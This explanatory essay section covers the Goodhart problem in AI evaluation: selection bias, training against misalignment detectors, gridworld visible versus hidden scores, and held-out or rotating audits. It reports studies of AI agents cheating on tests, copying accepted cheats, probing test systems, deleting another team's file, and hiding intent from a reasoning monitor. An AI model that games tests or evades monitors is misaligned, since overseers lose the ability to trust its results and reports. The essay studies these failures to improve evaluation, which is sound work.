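| Designs tested | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 21.8 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 35.5 | 17.7 |
| 10,000 | 54.5 | 27.2 |

An evaluator who selects the design that scores best on a measure is optimising that measure, even if no agent's reward contains it and the agents don't know it exists. Selection is therefore a kind of feedback, and the more designs the evaluator tests, the more the winner's score overstates its true value. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same problem in AI development, where developers can fit a model to a benchmark without training on it, by repeatedly testing the model and adjusting its settings.

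Selection still helps here, because the winner's true value rises along with its score, but the score overstates that value. If the evaluator had held out a second measure with an independent error, the winner of 100 designs would score 17.7 on it on average, which matches its average true value. But if the evaluator then used the second measure to choose among many winners, that measure would also overstate the value of the one chosen.

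El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if extreme errors in a measure are sufficiently more common than extreme true values, selecting more strictly by that measure eventually makes the result worse. For such cases, they suggest a rough limit on how selective to be, which depends on the correlation between the measure and the true value. With a correlation of 0.9, an evaluator should keep at least about the top half of designs, and even with 0.99, at least the top 14%.

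The standard equality formula can produce errors of this kind because it breaks down when returns are negative. For example, returns of 20 and −20.1 give an equality of 201.5 on a scale that should stop at 1. An evaluator who tested thousands of designs and automatically kept the one with the highest equality would end up with a case like this.

### Filtering and training

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that using a test to reject finished systems is much safer than using it in training. Suppose 10 of every 100 systems are good, and a test passes 90% of good systems and 10% of bad ones. Nine good systems and nine bad ones pass, so a system that passes has a 50% chance of being good. If developers instead train systems to pass the test, the post estimates that the chance will be about 10%, the same as with no test.

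The lower figure depends on the assumption that a small change can make a bad system pass. Training would then mostly turn bad systems that fail into bad systems that pass. In the post's analogy, Alice wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker, so she asks strangers to translate a sentence until one succeeds. Bob does the same but first puts the sentence and the prize on a poster, and the first person to see it looks up the translation.

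This is consistent with the example with normal errors, where selection leaves the relation between score and true value unchanged. An evaluator who knows that relation can halve the winner's score and be right on average. Training can change the relation by producing systems with larger errors than any the evaluator has seen, and the evaluator then can't know how much to discount their scores. Real development falls between these two cases, because developers use the results of earlier tests to decide what to try next.

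There is some direct evidence that training on a test spoils it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes how Baker and colleagues used a monitor to detect cheating on coding tasks by reading a model's written reasoning. When they added the monitor to the training reward and optimised strongly, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed its intention. Similarly, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that as they trained a model harder on an imperfect score, the score kept rising while true performance peaked and then fell. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the "true" performance in that experiment was the output of a fixed model that stood in for human judgement.

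### Language models in the gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao's rerun of *AI Safety Gridworlds* shows how visible and hidden scores compare for language models. They tested four models released in 2025 for 100 episodes in each world. The prompts described the grid and the possible actions but not the goal or the rewards. The table gives the average results for two of the models.

| World | GPT-5-mini, visible | GPT-5-mini, hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, visible | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, hidden |
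|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | 28.1 | 13.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Watering tomatoes | 13.3 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Pushing a box | 41.2 | 34.8 | 32.3 | 22.8 |
| Boat race | 9.4 | 12.7 | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Off switch | −33.4 | −17.8 | −1.6 | 41.3 |

The visible score was higher than the hidden score in the first three worlds. In the tomato world, for example, an agent can use a bucket to make every plant look watered, which raises only the visible score. But the gap between the scores is not a reliable sign of gaming. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini tended to move back and forth over one tile to collect points, yet its hidden score was higher than its visible one. The gaming is evident only when its low hidden score is compared with the 48.4 that Qwen scored by completing laps.

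A system can also get a good hidden score by accident. In the off-switch world, the hidden score is meant to reward agents that don't resist interruption, and it ignores episodes with an interruption. Qwen did well because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it. Çağatan and Zhao discovered this only by reading Qwen's reasoning, so someone still has to check why a system passed, even when the measure is held out.

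Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible score. Before training, these models did badly on both scores, with no such gap. In the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models ended with a visible score of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. In the absent-supervisor world, the largest model reached a visible score of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Longer memory, more precise credit for individual steps and prompts that encouraged exploration didn't solve the problem. Çağatan and Zhao think the models were competent enough to find a nearby reward immediately, so they never tried the safer route.

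In the largest model, training opened a gap of about 15 points between the visible and hidden scores, so the visible score became misleading. But the hidden score also rose well above its starting level, so training on an imperfect measure was better than not training at all.

### Cheating that spreads, and cheating rates that differ

Keeping a measure out of training doesn't stop agents from pursuing it if they learn that it decides whether their work is accepted. In Vaid's experiments, agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. Their instructions prohibited this. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. All the models had fixed weights, so they weren't being trained to pass the test.

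When agents worked alone without being told how acceptance worked, 7% cheated. In a follow-up, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who started with an empty record and weren't told this. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% of agents who had seen a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

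Better grading didn't stop the cheating either. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped more. In networks of 256 agents, 12% cheated after three rounds when honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when honest agents stayed silent.

These results matter for measuring groups because errors that spread don't average out. If each of 100 agents had an independent 7% chance of cheating, an evaluator could estimate the damage to the group's score fairly well. But if nearly every agent copies a cheat once one has been accepted, the score could be almost right one day and almost worthless the next, and testing agents one at a time would not reveal this.

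Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming tasks, so we don't know how often such outbreaks start on their own in other kinds of work.

Other tests also find large differences between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so models from a single developer can differ widely. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent's own task would look complete, and the harm would show up only in a measure that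 included the other team.

Cheating can also greatly inflate a score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and checked every run. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions against cheating reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when told not to. Cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test system, which shows how agents can switch to methods that a rule doesn't cover.

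Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempted cheating in every model it examined. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rate over 475 runs was 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and suggests that training methods strongly influence cheating. That is a reason for optimism about training models not to cheat, which AISI calls a more fundamental fix than detection. However, a low rate on any test could mean that a model has learned either to behave well or to avoid detection. To tell which, an evaluator needs tests that the developer hasn't used.

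### What it costs to hold a measure back

If no agent, planner or designer pursues a property, the system will have it only by luck. If Li and Dennis had used their measure of power only as a test in the cooking game, they would have had a trustworthy record of the danger, but they would have missed the chance to more than halve it by giving up about 10% of the reward.

A measure must also influence decisions to protect anyone. In the example with normal errors, an evaluator who picks a design at random keeps the measure independent but gets an average true value of 0, while one who picks the highest-scoring of 100 designs gets 17.7. The second evaluator's score is misleading, but the people affected by the system are much better off. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* makes the related point that researchers can improve their methods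 by repeatedly testing, or even training, against detectors of misaligned AI.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post about filtering, uses Bayes' rule to compare the options:

$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad})} \times \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

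The first fraction on the right measures how well the test distinguishes good systems from bad ones, and the second measures how common good systems are. Training on the test usually lowers the first but may raise the second. In the earlier example, filtering gives odds of 9 × 1/9 = 1, or a 50% chance that a system is good. Suppose training on the test makes every system pass, so that the test no longer distinguishes good systems from bad ones, but also makes 60% of systems good. The odds are then 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, or a 60% chance, which is better than filtering achieved.

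Filtering also takes more attempts. Only 18% of systems pass in the example, so developers would have to train between five and six on average to get one that passes. If they could train only one, they would have a 10% chance of a good system without training on the test and a 60% chance with it. The attempts also may not be independent. When several systems fail, the most likely explanation may be that the whole method is bad. The sensible response is then to change the method, but that uses the test as feedback.

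Any useful measure feeds back into the system to some extent, so an evaluator has to decide how strongly each one should influence it. Training on a measure makes most sense when the measure is hard to raise without improving what it is meant to measure, when failure would do serious harm, and when there will be few chances to try again. Keeping a measure out of training makes more sense when agents can easily fake a good result, or when the evaluator has no other way to find out whether training worked.

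### Limits instead of targets

One compromise is to require an acceptable score without rewarding higher scores. For example, a platform could require equality of at least 0.8 and let its agents pursue their own goals above that level. Like soft maximisation, this reduces the pressure to find extreme cases where the measure fails.

How much the limit helps depends on how the errors are distributed. In the example with normal errors, suppose the evaluator picks at random from the designs that score at least 10. On average, the chosen design will score 18.3 and have a true value of 9.2. This overstatement is smaller than for the best of 100 designs, but the true value is also about half as high, so the limit isn't worth using in this case. It makes more sense when a few designs have enormous errors, especially if the evaluator also investigates scores that look too good to be true.

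Another problem is that agents trained to meet a limit have no reason to go beyond it. A design that scores exactly 10 has an expected true value of 5, and there is a 76% chance that its true value is below 10. An evaluator who wants an average true value of 10 at the limit would have to set the limit at 20.

### Training on one measure and testing on another

Another compromise is to train on one measure and hold out a related one. A designer could train agents to limit the harm each could do in a single step, while an evaluator tests how much harm they could do over ten steps. If the agents had replaced quick ways of causing harm with slow ones, the ten-step test would show it. A designer who trains on the Gini coefficient could likewise test the return of the worst-off agent, which levelling down does not improve.

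The two measures need to have different flaws. The winner of 100 designs in the earlier example has a true value of 17.7 and scores 35.5 on the first measure. If the second measure's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, the winner will score 26.6 on it, so half the overstatement remains. Two inequality indices computed from the same faulty log of rewards would share the log's errors. An evaluator can check for shared flaws by training a system on one measure and recording how much worse the others become at detecting the problem.

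*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, tracks the correlation between the training reward and the true reward during training. A value near 1 is healthy, and a fall towards 0 or below is a warning that the model is exploiting the training reward. But a low correlation doesn't always mean that further optimisation is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that with normally distributed errors, the correlation among the highest-scoring designs falls towards zero even while their true value keeps rising, which they call benign Goodhart. The evaluator should therefore also check whether the held-out score is still improving. A second statistic in *Better Call Reward* does this by comparing the gains in the two rewards.

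### Audits that change

An evaluator can also change the measures from one audit to the next. Suppose each audit uses two of ten measures, chosen at random. A system that fails only one of the ten has an 80% chance of passing any given audit but only a 33% chance of passing five in a row. A designer therefore takes a risk by neglecting any measure, even though each audit omits most of them.

The individual test cases can change too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends private test sets and regular new examples, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can detect whenever an agent uses one. An evaluator could plant new shortcuts for every audit, such as an unguarded way for one agent to take another's share.

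When audits change, it is hard to compare results over time, because a better score may only mean an easier test. Keeping a few measures the same would help, though designers would gradually adapt to them. Each time an audit leads to a change in the system, the measures it used become less independent of the system's design. Evaluators should therefore record how often each measure has influenced a decision, and replace those that have done so many times.

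### Who chooses the measure

So far, the evaluator has known what counts as a good result. In the gridworlds, the designers decide this when they write the hidden score. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that judging an agent by a score it can't observe may seem unfair, but reply that such situations are likely to arise in practice. This answer is reasonable for a program on a grid, but less satisfactory when the agents work for people who disagree about how much inequality matters.

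Suppose a platform must choose one of three systems, each with three agents. For each system, the table shows the equal share per agent that would be as good as the actual shares by Atkinson's standard, which gives more weight to the agents with the smallest shares as ε rises.

| System | Returns | Inequality ignored | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 8, 8) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | (4, 12, 20) | 12 | 9.9 | 7.8 |
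| C | (1, 5, 30) | 12 | 5.3 | 2.4 |

System B is best at ε = 1 and system A at ε = 2. If inequality doesn't matter, B and C are equally good. More data about the systems can't settle how much inequality should matter, because that is a question of values. Agent 1's owner does best under A, agent 2's under B and agent 3's under C, so each could find a principled-sounding reason to prefer the measure that favours them. The parties should therefore choose the measure before they know which position they will have, or at least before anyone sees the results.

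People may not need to agree on everything. Anyone who accepts an ε of 1 or 2 will rank C last, so they can rule it out and argue only about A and B. Limits also help, because people who disagree about the ideal distribution may still agree that nobody should fall below some minimum.

This kind of disagreement is another reason to keep a measure of inequality out of training. A designer who puts Atkinson's index into the agents' rewards has to pick one ε, and that choice then affects everyone who deals with the agents. If the index is kept out of the rewards, a regulator, a users' group and the platform's owner can each apply it to the same system with their own ε and publish the results. Somebody still has to decide whether the system may operate, but the people affected can see which value judgement the decision depends on.

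Whoever makes that decision needs some authority to do so. A platform's owner has the data but also profits from the outcome, and a developer who picks the test for its own system has a reason to pick an easy one. A public regulator has a better claim to speak for everyone, though it may know less about the system. The people affected could vote on the rules, as some agents in the simulated fishing communities did, but a majority could choose a measure that overlooks the people who are worst off.

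Legitimacy also seems to conflict with secrecy. People should know the standards by which an evaluator judges them, but a held-out test works best when designers can't prepare for it. Schools face the same problem with exams and solve it by publishing the syllabus but not the questions. An evaluator could likewise announce that it will measure inequality and relative power, explain who chose the measures and why, and keep only the test cases secret until the audit is over.
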